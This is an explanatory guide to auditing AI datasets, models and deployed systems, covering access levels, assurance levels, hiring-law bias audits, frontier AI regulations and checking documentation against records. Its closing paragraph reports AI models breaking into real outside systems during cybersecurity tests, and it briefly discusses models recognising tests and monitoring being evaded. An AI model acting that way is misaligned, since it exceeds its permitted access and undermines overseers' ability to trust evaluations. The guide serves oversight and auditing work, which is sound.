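# Auditing AI datasets, models and deployed systems: what an auditor needs to examine

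## What it means to audit a dataset, a model or a deployed system

In an AI audit, an auditor systematically examines evidence about an AI system, checks it against a stated claim or standard, and reports a conclusion. The claim usually comes from the developer, who might say that a score identifies the patients who most need help or that a chatbot refuses to assist with building weapons. The standard can come from a law, an industry body or the developer's own safety policy. Auditors have examined software that scores patients and criminal defendants and, more recently, frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

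An auditor may examine a dataset, a model or a deployed system. A dataset is a collection of examples that developers use to train or test a model. A model is a trained program that uses numerical weights to turn inputs into outputs. A deployed system is a model in use, together with its instructions, filters, tools, users and procedures. Everyday talk of "the algorithm" does not distinguish between these three, which matters for auditing because one can pass inspection while the fault is in another.

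### One hospital score, taken apart

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra appointments and attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to rank candidates. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such product at a large academic hospital.

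The dataset consisted of insurance claims covering age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Each patient's label, the value the model learns to predict, was their total medical spending in the following year. The model turned a year of claims into a risk score. In the deployed system, the hospital used that score to flag patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment automatically and to refer those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

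The problem was that the label recorded spending on patients, when the hospital wanted to find sick people. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. As a result, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

An auditor who tested only the model would probably have missed this, because the score predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. Inspecting only the dataset might not have revealed the fault either, since every dollar in the claims could be correct. An auditor can find it by comparing the label with the purpose for which the hospital used the score. Doctors at the end of the process corrected only a small part of the bias.

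Faults can also lie in the model or the deployed system. Even if the developer had used a sound measure of illness as the label, the training procedure might have fitted the common conditions well and the rare ones badly, and an auditor who examined only the dataset would miss this. Or the model might be excellent, but the hospital might feed it claims that are two years old, which the auditor could not discover from the model's weights.

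The same separation applies to frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same model can behave differently depending on its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), its filters, the tools it can use and the rules that route requests between models. The paper uses the term configuration drift for later changes of this kind that leave an audit's conclusion out of date. A system's safety also can't be inferred simply from the safety of its parts. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still contribute to harm inside software that lets it take a long chain of actions, and a model with worrying abilities may pose little risk behind strong controls. A finding about a model therefore applies to a deployed system only if the auditor has shown that the tested configuration matches the one in use.

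Even that match can be lost without any change to the software. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) observes that users change their behaviour in response to a system's outputs, and that incoming data drifts away from the data developers tested on.

### Audits and other kinds of test

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically against standards set beforehand. Brundage and colleagues divide the work into verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or characterises the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. A frontier audit, as they define it, includes both, because a company that claims very little would otherwise pass easily.

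A benchmark is narrower, consisting of a fixed set of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. For the hospital score, it might use the records of ten thousand past patients and measure how closely predicted spending matched actual spending. In a red-team exercise, experts try to make a system fail, adapting their approach as they learn. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same distinction between fixed inputs and a dynamic attack. A red team at the hospital might try to push healthy patients over the cut-off by adding harmless billing codes to their records.

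An auditor can use both as evidence, but should start from the claim that the score finds the patients with the greatest health needs, and look for evidence that would show it to be false. That evidence would be blood pressure readings, laboratory results and diagnoses, which a benchmark of spending does not contain.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low, and that the outcome depends on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. If a model produces a harmful answer once in a hundred tries, a thousand independent tries will almost certainly expose it. If it does so once in a million, the same thousand tries will find nothing 99.9 per cent of the time. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates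 the limits of what such tests can show. Kaur checked eight sets of tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. An auditor who receives a clean report still has to ask whether there were enough tests to expose the harm in question.

A developer's own evaluation may use the same tests as an audit, often with better access to the model than any outsider gets. The difference is that the developer chooses the tests and decides when to stop and what to publish. According to Brundage and colleagues, public accounts rarely give enough detail for a reader to tell exactly how a test was run, whether its result generalises, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. An auditor with sufficient access can rerun a sample of the tests and check that the model in the report is the one customers use.

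### First, second and third parties

A first-party auditor works for the organisation that built the system. A second-party auditor acts for a customer, such as a hospital that wants to check a score before buying it. A third-party auditor neither built the system nor buys or uses it. These definitions follow *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which takes the terms from older auditing practice, where second-party audits typically check that a supplier has kept to its contract.

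Other writers use the same terms differently, and they disagree mostly about auditors whom the developer pays. If a developer pays a consultancy to audit its product, *Outsider Oversight* allows that this may be a third-party audit, though it notes that some would not call paid work "external oversight". *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes the same consultancy as a second party, because it counts an organisation as a third party only if it has no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the consultancy an "external" auditor and reserves "third-party" for auditors that the audited organisation has not hired, such as regulators, non-profit groups and journalists. A reader who sees the phrase "independent third-party audit" in a company's announcement should therefore find out who paid and whether the auditor could have published an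 unwelcome result.

### What the auditor can see

Three terms, which come from software testing, describe how far an auditor can see into a model:

- Black-box access means that the auditor can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing else. An auditor of the hospital score could submit two invented patients who differ only in last year's spending and see how far apart their scores fall.
- Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as output probabilities or the model's written reasoning, the intermediate steps that many language models produce before an answer. When a language model declines a dangerous request, the probabilities can show whether it declined by a wide margin or came close to complying.
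- White-box access opens up the weights and the internal activations, which are the numbers that the model computes on the way from input to output. The auditor can also fine-tune the model, that is, train it a little further, to find out whether a dangerous ability lies dormant behind its refusals.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) tabulates which techniques each level of access permits. It also explains that black-box access makes it hard to distinguish the model from the rest of the system, because the auditor cannot examine the components separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, an auditor with only black-box access cannot tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the answer. The two cases call for different conclusions because an operator can quickly switch off a filter.

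Access to a model's weights does not include access to its training data, source code, design documents or internal test results, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access. In the hospital case, scores and health records were enough to reveal that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. But to explain why, Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know what the developer had trained the model to predict. They note that researchers without such information can only guess at the mechanism.

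"Grey-box" is the least settled of the three terms. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sometimes includes written reasoning under black-box access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" differently, for the logs, system prompts and records of tool use that a company holds when it runs a model bought from someone else. Readers therefore learn little from a report of "grey-box access" unless the auditor lists the actual materials.

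### The case for outside audits

Brundage and colleagues argue that asking companies to publish more is not enough, because much of the relevant information has to stay confidential. A full description of a model's safeguards would help people who want to get around them, and training methods are trade secrets. Most readers would also lack the expertise to judge whether a published test result supports the conclusion a company draws from it. An auditor can read the confidential material under agreed terms and publish a conclusion that others can rely on.

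The remaining argument for outside auditors concerns incentives. Without them, companies assess their own work while competing to release products quickly. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early, and they cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about industries that certify themselves. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023), an early statement of the case by an organisation founded to audit frontier models, suggests that even without deliberate pressure, internal auditors may go easy on colleagues because they do not want to slow them down. It adds that several independent checks with different blind spots catch more than one check does.

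The diagnosis seems sound, and there is some direct evidence for the remedy. Brundage and colleagues report that the British and American government testing institutes found safety problems before release, and that developers then fixed them. Much of the remaining case relies on analogy with other industries. Many of the advocates also work for organisations that carry out such assessments, though that does not make them wrong. Apollo Research itself warns that audits could create false confidence, give a company cover for poor practice, or lead developers to tune their systems to the audit. It also holds that auditors' recommendations need regulatory authority behind them. These are reasons to state exactly what an audit covered, and they count against careless audits more than against auditing as a safety practice. A harder problem is whether auditors can stay independent of the companies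 that pay them or give them access.

### Origins, and the order of the work

AI auditing borrows from financial audit, in which independent accountants read confidential books and publish an opinion, and from product testing by bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories. It developed more directly from studies of algorithmic discrimination. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a score that American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often than White ones. The developer replied that the score met a different test of fairness. Vadlamani and colleagues note that analysts can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data when nobody has fixed the criterion. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) then proposed giving outside auditors secure access to developers' private information to check safety claims, although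 no established techniques for this existed yet. Frontier developers later began to admit outside testers, mostly with black-box access. In 2025 the evaluation group METR reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach even the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

An auditor's tasks follow a rough order, although findings at one stage often send the auditor back to an earlier one. The auditor first settles which claim to examine, against which standard and with how much certainty, then reads the documentation and compares it with the underlying records. The auditor next examines the training data, including where it came from and what its labels measure. The auditor then negotiates enough access to the model to answer the question, tests it, and judges how far the results support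 a conclusion. Because the developer supplies most of the material, the auditor also confirms that it is genuine and that the tested model is the one in service. The audit then covers the deployed system's settings, logs and effects on people, as well as who makes decisions at the company behind it, what the staff say, and which models the company runs only internally. The report gives the conclusion, the access the auditor had, and the conditions under which the conclusion holds, so that a hospital that later changes its cut-off knows it needs another audit.

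## Setting the question: which claim, which standard, how much certainty

Developers rarely state their claims in a form that an auditor can check. "The model is safe" might mean that it refuses to help with weapons or that nobody can steal its weights, and testing one provides no evidence about the other. So the auditor first rewrites the claim so that a specific finding could disprove it. The auditor also needs a standard to judge the system against, and must decide how certain the conclusion needs to be, because that determines how much time and access to request.

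### From a vague claim to a testable one

Suppose an invented company says that its chatbot is safe. When the auditor asks what this means, the company explains that nobody can use the chatbot to learn how to make a chemical weapon. That names a harm, but it leaves six things open:

- Object: the claim could concern the model alone or the whole deployed system. Suppose the company means its public app, in which a separate filter screens the model's answers. The result will then not cover business customers who reach the same model without the filter.
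- Version: the company changes the app often, so the auditor writes down the model's version number, the system prompt and the filter settings.
- Property: "helps with chemical weapons" has to become something a tester can observe. The auditor might ask chemists to write 300 requests, along with a marking guide that separates a usable answer from ordinary textbook chemistry.
- Threshold: hardly any system refuses every time, so the auditor needs a number. Here it is that fewer than 1 request in 100 gets a usable answer.
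- Conditions: a student who types a request once and a specialist who spends a day rephrasing it will see very different failure rates. The auditor decides to use trained testers and give them up to an hour per request.
- Date: the conclusion describes the app on the days of the test.

The claim is now that on 1 December 2026 the public app, running model version 4.2 with the system prompt and filter in use that day, gave usable answers to fewer than 1 in 100 requests of this kind when trained testers spent up to an hour on each. The auditor's report should state this claim rather than the much broader "the model is safe".

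The threshold also determines how many requests an auditor must test. If the true failure rate were 1 in 100, 300 independent requests would produce no failures about 5 per cent of the time, so a run without failures is fairly good evidence that the rate is lower. One tester would need up to 300 hours, or about eight working weeks, to complete that run. A threshold of 1 in 10,000 would require roughly 30,000 requests without a failure and about fifteen years of the same tester's time. An auditor who needs that much confidence has to automate the attacks or find another kind of evidence.

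The auditor, not the company, should set the threshold, and should do so before seeing any results. A company that has already run the test privately knows which threshold it can meet. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should define the measures and criteria themselves instead of confirming the ones a company has selected, while giving the company a chance to correct factual errors.

### A narrow question: New York City's hiring law

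New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, shows what happens when a law specifies the property and leaves out the threshold. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city must first obtain a bias audit from an independent auditor, no more than a year old, and post a summary of the results. The city's rules define the measure exactly:

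impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40 per cent of the men who apply and 28 per cent of the women, the impact ratio for women is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. The auditor calculates these ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores instead of yes-or-no decisions, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

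The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and go on using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Many auditors compare the ratio with the "four-fifths rule" in federal guidelines of 1978, under which regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. But a ratio below 0.80 can arise by chance when the tool has assessed few people. With 25 men and 25 women, selection rates of 40 and 28 per cent mean that the tool selected ten men and seven women, a gap that chance could easily produce. With 2,500 of each, the same rates mean that it selected 1,000 men and 700 women, a gap that chance does not plausibly explain.

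The question is narrow in other ways too. The ratio does not measure whether the tool finds good workers, so a tool that chose applicants by lottery would score close to 1. The required calculations leave out age and disability. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit of other employers' data, in which case the posted figure does not describe its own applicants.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. An employer with no audit on its website might be ignoring the law, or it might have no tool that the law covers. The researchers could not tell which, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Nearly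 all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8, and the researchers suggest that employers' discretion may also explain this.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied mainly on complaints from the public, but it received two in two years, and applicants can't easily complain about a tool if they don't know that an employer used it.

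### Where the standards for frontier models come from

The rules for frontier models have roughly the opposite weakness. They cover very large harms but mostly leave the measures and thresholds to the developer. They also differ in how much they require of outside reviewers.

The European Union's AI Act goes furthest among the rules already in force. It obliges providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. The requirement to bring in an outside evaluator comes from the accompanying Code of Practice of July 2025, not from the Act itself. Companies may sign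 the code to show that they comply with the Act.

Signatories to the Code agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They may skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. If they found no evaluator, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. An auditor assessing compliance with the Code therefore has to check the grounds for any exemption as well as the evaluations.

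California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. It applies most fully to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Such a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the statute's text as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess the risks and to judge whether its safeguards work. With each new frontier model, the developer must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but it could comply by truthfully reporting that it involved none.

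SB 53 gives an auditor a claim to check, because it forbids a large developer to make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its own framework. But the developer writes that framework, and an analysis for the California State Assembly notes that the bill prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, points out that a company could lawfully write that it does "essentially nothing" about these risks because it considers them unimportant. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as a starting point, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Both points seem right. Disclosure laws let an auditor establish whether a company keeps its promises, but the auditor needs another standard to judge whether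 those promises are good enough.

New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin on 1 January 2027, now follows much the same pattern after amendments in 2026. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California allows 15 days. Neither state requires an audit. An earlier draft of SB 53 required annual audits, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors could enter the business first, according to another California State Assembly analysis. The final law dropped the requirement. California has since passed laws that set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state registry of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

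Illinois became the first state to require audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that from 1 January 2028 each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party for an annual audit. The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain every deviation and recommend improvements. A developer that fails to have the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published.

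The scope and method of the Illinois audit both need to be settled before work starts. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations and of the related internal controls, while DLA Piper (2026) describes one limited to the section on safety frameworks. On method, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the requirement that audits be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025 that standards for assessing frontier AI were still at an early stage. ARI's objection to SB 53 also applies in part to the Illinois law, which lists the topics a framework must address but lets the developer set the thresholds against which the auditor will measure it.

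Companies' own safety policies are often the most specific standards available, because they name particular capabilities and the safeguards each one triggers. Their requirements for outside review are looser. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to seeking independent evaluations if it judged that a release warranted deeper testing and if suitable evaluators were available. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires outside review of the company's risk reports only in certain circumstances. Companies can also rewrite these policies, so an auditor should record the version of the policy as carefully as the version of the model. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.

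The newest standard is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers: internal controls on models' capabilities and behavior, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

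The Accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan and timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

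The order of these dates is awkward because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has written the standards the auditor is meant to apply. The auditor's task has also become less clear. Under the Accord, it was to assess whether the controls work. In the White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, it is "to monitor model safety", which could cover many different tasks. An auditor who takes such a job would do well to get the claim, the threshold and the list of models in writing before starting.

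### How much certainty: the AI Assurance Levels

A standard doesn't settle how thorough the audit should be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The level describes the strength of the evidence, not the safety of the company, so an audit with a high AAL could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. They give their own cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

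| Level | Duration | Typical access (each level adds to the one above) | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system, with output probabilities and written reasoning; safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
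| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use; interviews across several departments | Negligence; departures from policy in the areas examined; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; full training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs; changes that invalidate earlier findings | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
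| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records throughout; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

The largest step is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the two lower levels, the auditor looks mainly for mistakes and assumes that the company is not lying. At AAL-1, the auditor of the invented chatbot would take the company's word that the tested version is the one customers use. At AAL-2, the auditor would check this independently but could still miss a second version that the company had hidden. Neither level therefore gives much assurance to a reader who suspects the company of fraud. According to the paper, even AAL-3 would not satisfy a very sceptical party when the stakes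 are very high. The idea for AAL-4 comes partly from arms control, where each side expects the other to cheat if it can, and the paper suggests that an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need AAL-4.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to become practical between early and mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at the time. If significant investment began soon, they guessed that AAL-3 could be achieved by "possibly early 2027" and AAL-4 by "possibly late 2027". They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

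The choice of assurance level depends on how much harm a wrong conclusion would do. A business that wants an assistant to summarise its meetings can probably accept AAL-1. A government deciding whether to permit a model with dangerous biological knowledge has reason to want more certainty than auditors can yet provide, and it should treat an AAL-1 result as one piece of evidence among several.

### Right about the part, wrong about the whole

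An auditor can answer a well-framed question correctly and still mislead the reader about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error: the auditor, or the reader, treats a finding about one part as if it settled the risk from the whole. They describe four ways in which it happens, and any of them could undo the chatbot audit:

- Portfolio blindness: the public app passes, but the company's researchers use an unfiltered version of the same model with broader permissions. The auditor examined the best-behaved member of a large family.
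- Configuration drift: a week after the test, the company relaxes the filter because it was blocking chemistry students. Checks for such changes belong with the work of confirming that the evidence is genuine.
- Non-compositional safety: the app refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, yet it answers ten innocent-looking questions about the separate steps in ten separate chats. Each answer is acceptable, and a user can put them together.
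- Boundary mismatch: the app has strong passwords, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, while the company keeps the model's weights on a poorly protected internal server. A thief who copies the weights can run the model with no filter at all. The paper notes that intruders have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies.

Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the most important unit of analysis and examine its models, systems, computing hardware and decision-making together. The argument is persuasive for frontier developers, because the public may never see most of their riskier systems. Auditing a whole company is also expensive. An AAL-1 audit can rule out only some errors, such as mistaking a test of the model for a test of the system around it, and its conclusions reveal little about the rest of the company.

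A narrow audit can still be useful if nobody applies its conclusion beyond what was tested. Before agreeing to the scope, the auditor can ask the company for a list of the model versions it runs, who can use each one and where it keeps the weights. If the company declines, the auditor can still test the app, but should state in the report that the conclusion covers only the app and that the company withheld the list.

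## Reading the documentation and checking it against records

Developers have usually written a great deal about their own product before an audit begins. These documents are quick to read, and they commit the developer to specific claims that the auditor can check against the underlying logs, test results and minutes. The formats cover different information, so it helps to know beforehand what each is likely to leave out.

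### What each kind of document covers

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the one an electronics manufacturer supplies with a component. In this datasheet, the creators explain why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses suit it and who maintains it. In a datasheet for the hospital score's training data, the creators would have had to state that the label was the next year's spending, and a careful buyer might then have asked whether spending is a good measure of illness. But a datasheet contains only what the creators know and choose to write down. It also doesn't cover what a later developer did with the data, such as dropping half of it.

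Model cards do a similar job for trained models. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, asked developers to describe a model's intended uses, its training and test data, and its performance, with separate results for different groups of people. A card for the hospital score would still have looked reassuring, because the score predicted spending about equally well for Black and White patients.

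Frontier developers publish system cards, which describe a model, the safeguards around it and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. These can run to hundreds of pages. They describe the product at release, so they miss later changes, and they usually give summary scores without the model's individual answers.

The European Union has added two documents. Companies that sign the Code of Practice fill in a Model Documentation Form, which covers the model's architecture and size, its training process, its data sources, and the computing power and energy it used. The form is not public, but the regulator can ask for it, and the company gives parts of it to businesses that build on the model. The AI Act requires a public summary of training content. Under the European Commission's template, a company names its main datasets and lists the internet domains from which it scraped the most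 material, generally the top 10 per cent. A newspaper could find its website on that list but could not learn which articles the company copied. Under the Code, companies report tests of dangerous abilities in a separate safety report.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for aircraft and nuclear plants. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the possible arguments for advanced AI into four kinds: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, it would behave well even though it could do harm, or AI advisers that have earned trust judge it to be safe. An auditor needs to know which of these the developer relies on, because a test of the model's abilities does not support an argument about controls.

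Risk reports have much in common with safety cases, although a developer can also use one to conclude that a risk is high. In the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment, which means AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend, consists of eight numbered claims and a list of limitations. The numbering lets a reader see how the argument fits together. Claim 3, for example, is that severe, unnoticed misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence, each of which it considers enough to make such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent, but they support it much less if they share a weakness. One possible shared weakness, included in the list of limitations, is that models may recognise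 tests more often than Anthropic believes. That could distort both the company's assessment of its current models and its experience with earlier ones, which are two of the four lines of evidence.

Auditors also need to document their own work. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard way to report who the auditors were, what they examined, which methods they used, what access they had, what protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the result. They read existing evaluation reports and found that most omitted important context, including conflicts of interest and the type of access to the model.

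### How much developers fill in

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Fewer than half of the roughly 75,000 models had a card, though those that did accounted for about 90 per cent of downloads. About 74 per cent of the cards had something on training, but only 17 per cent covered limitations and 15 per cent covered evaluation, the subjects that matter most for safety. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Downloads rose moderately afterwards, which suggests that developers have some commercial reason to document their models.

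Popular datasets are much more likely than obscure ones to have complete dataset cards. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, found that 86 per cent of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets on the same site had every recommended section, compared with 7.9 per cent of the cards for datasets with no downloads.

Many of the developers on Hugging Face are small teams or hobbyists, so these figures are weak evidence about the largest companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers those, scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a specific piece of information, such as how much computing power the company used for training, and a company earns a point for disclosing it. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies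 disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models after release.

The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed some of the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. It is clearer that scores are low than that they have fallen. The index measures how much companies disclose, not whether their disclosures are accurate, so a high score mainly means that an auditor has more statements to check.

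### Tracing a sentence to its records

An auditor can't check every statement in a 200-page system card. The auditor can start from the safety conclusion, work backwards through the statements that support it, and select those that would invalidate the conclusion if they were false. The auditor can also check a few statements chosen at random, so that the company can't predict which pages will get attention.

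For each statement on the list, the auditor asks for the primary record, which is one produced at the time, such as a training log, the file of answers from a test run or the minutes of a meeting. A slide that summarises the test run is another statement by the company, so the auditor traces it to a primary record too. The auditor then recalculates the published figure from the record, or reruns a sample of the test, and logs every mismatch and the company's explanation. This includes harmless mismatches, because many careless errors are a reason to distrust the figures nobody has checked.

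Suppose the company with the invented chatbot publishes this sentence in its system card: "Before release, expert testers put 1,200 dangerous chemistry requests to the app, which gave usable answers to 0.5 per cent of them, below our release threshold of 1 per cent." The decision to release the app depends on this sentence, which contains at least six claims.

| Words in the sentence | Primary record | What the auditor finds |
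|---|---|---|
| "Before release" | Dates in the test log; release record | The test ended on 6 March and the release was on 20 March. No mismatch |
| "expert testers" | Contracts and list of testers | Eight of the twelve were chemists. The others were company staff with no training in chemistry |
| "1,200 … requests" | File of requests and answers | The testers sent 1,200 requests, but 200 timed out and have no answer |
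| "the app" | Settings file for the test; release record | Same model version, system prompt and filter. No mismatch |
| "0.5 per cent" | Marked answers; the script that calculated the rate | Markers judged six answers usable. The script counted the 200 time-outs as refusals |
| "our release threshold of 1 per cent" | Minutes of the safety committee | On 2 March the threshold was "fewer than 1 in 200". The committee raised it to 1 in 100 on 9 March |

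The time-outs alone make little difference, because six usable answers out of 1,000 is 0.6 per cent, still below the threshold. The marking matters more, so the auditor draws 200 answers at random from the 994 that the company's markers judged harmless and gives them to two chemists who have not seen the earlier marks. The chemists find two usable answers. If the same proportion holds among all 994, the markers missed about ten, which would bring the total to about 16 in 1,000, or 1.6 per cent.

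That would put the app over the threshold, but two answers are weak evidence. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 4 per cent. The auditor can report that the records do not support the sentence, but not yet that it is false. To find out, the chemists would have to mark the remaining 794 answers. This would take about forty hours at three minutes each, and would be worth the expense.

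The published result of 0.5 per cent is exactly 1 in 200, so the app failed the threshold in force during the test. According to the minutes, the committee relaxed that threshold three days later. It may have had a good reason, but a reader of the system card would assume that the company chose its threshold before it saw the result. The auditor's report should correct that impression.

Auditors have found errors like these in practice. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff to argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had counted one missing response as a negative one, the same kind of mistake as treating a time-out as a refusal. METR also objected to the survey's small sample, framing and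 coarse questions. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, supported it. But it judged the evidence in the report inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. An auditor should assess the conclusion and the evidence separately, since a company that reaches the right conclusion on poor evidence may reach the wrong one about its next model.

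Assembling records for an outsider can expose a mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that it had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found no further incidents of similar severity. Because the original search was incomplete, an auditor who recounted only the incidents on the company's list would have arrived at the same wrong total.

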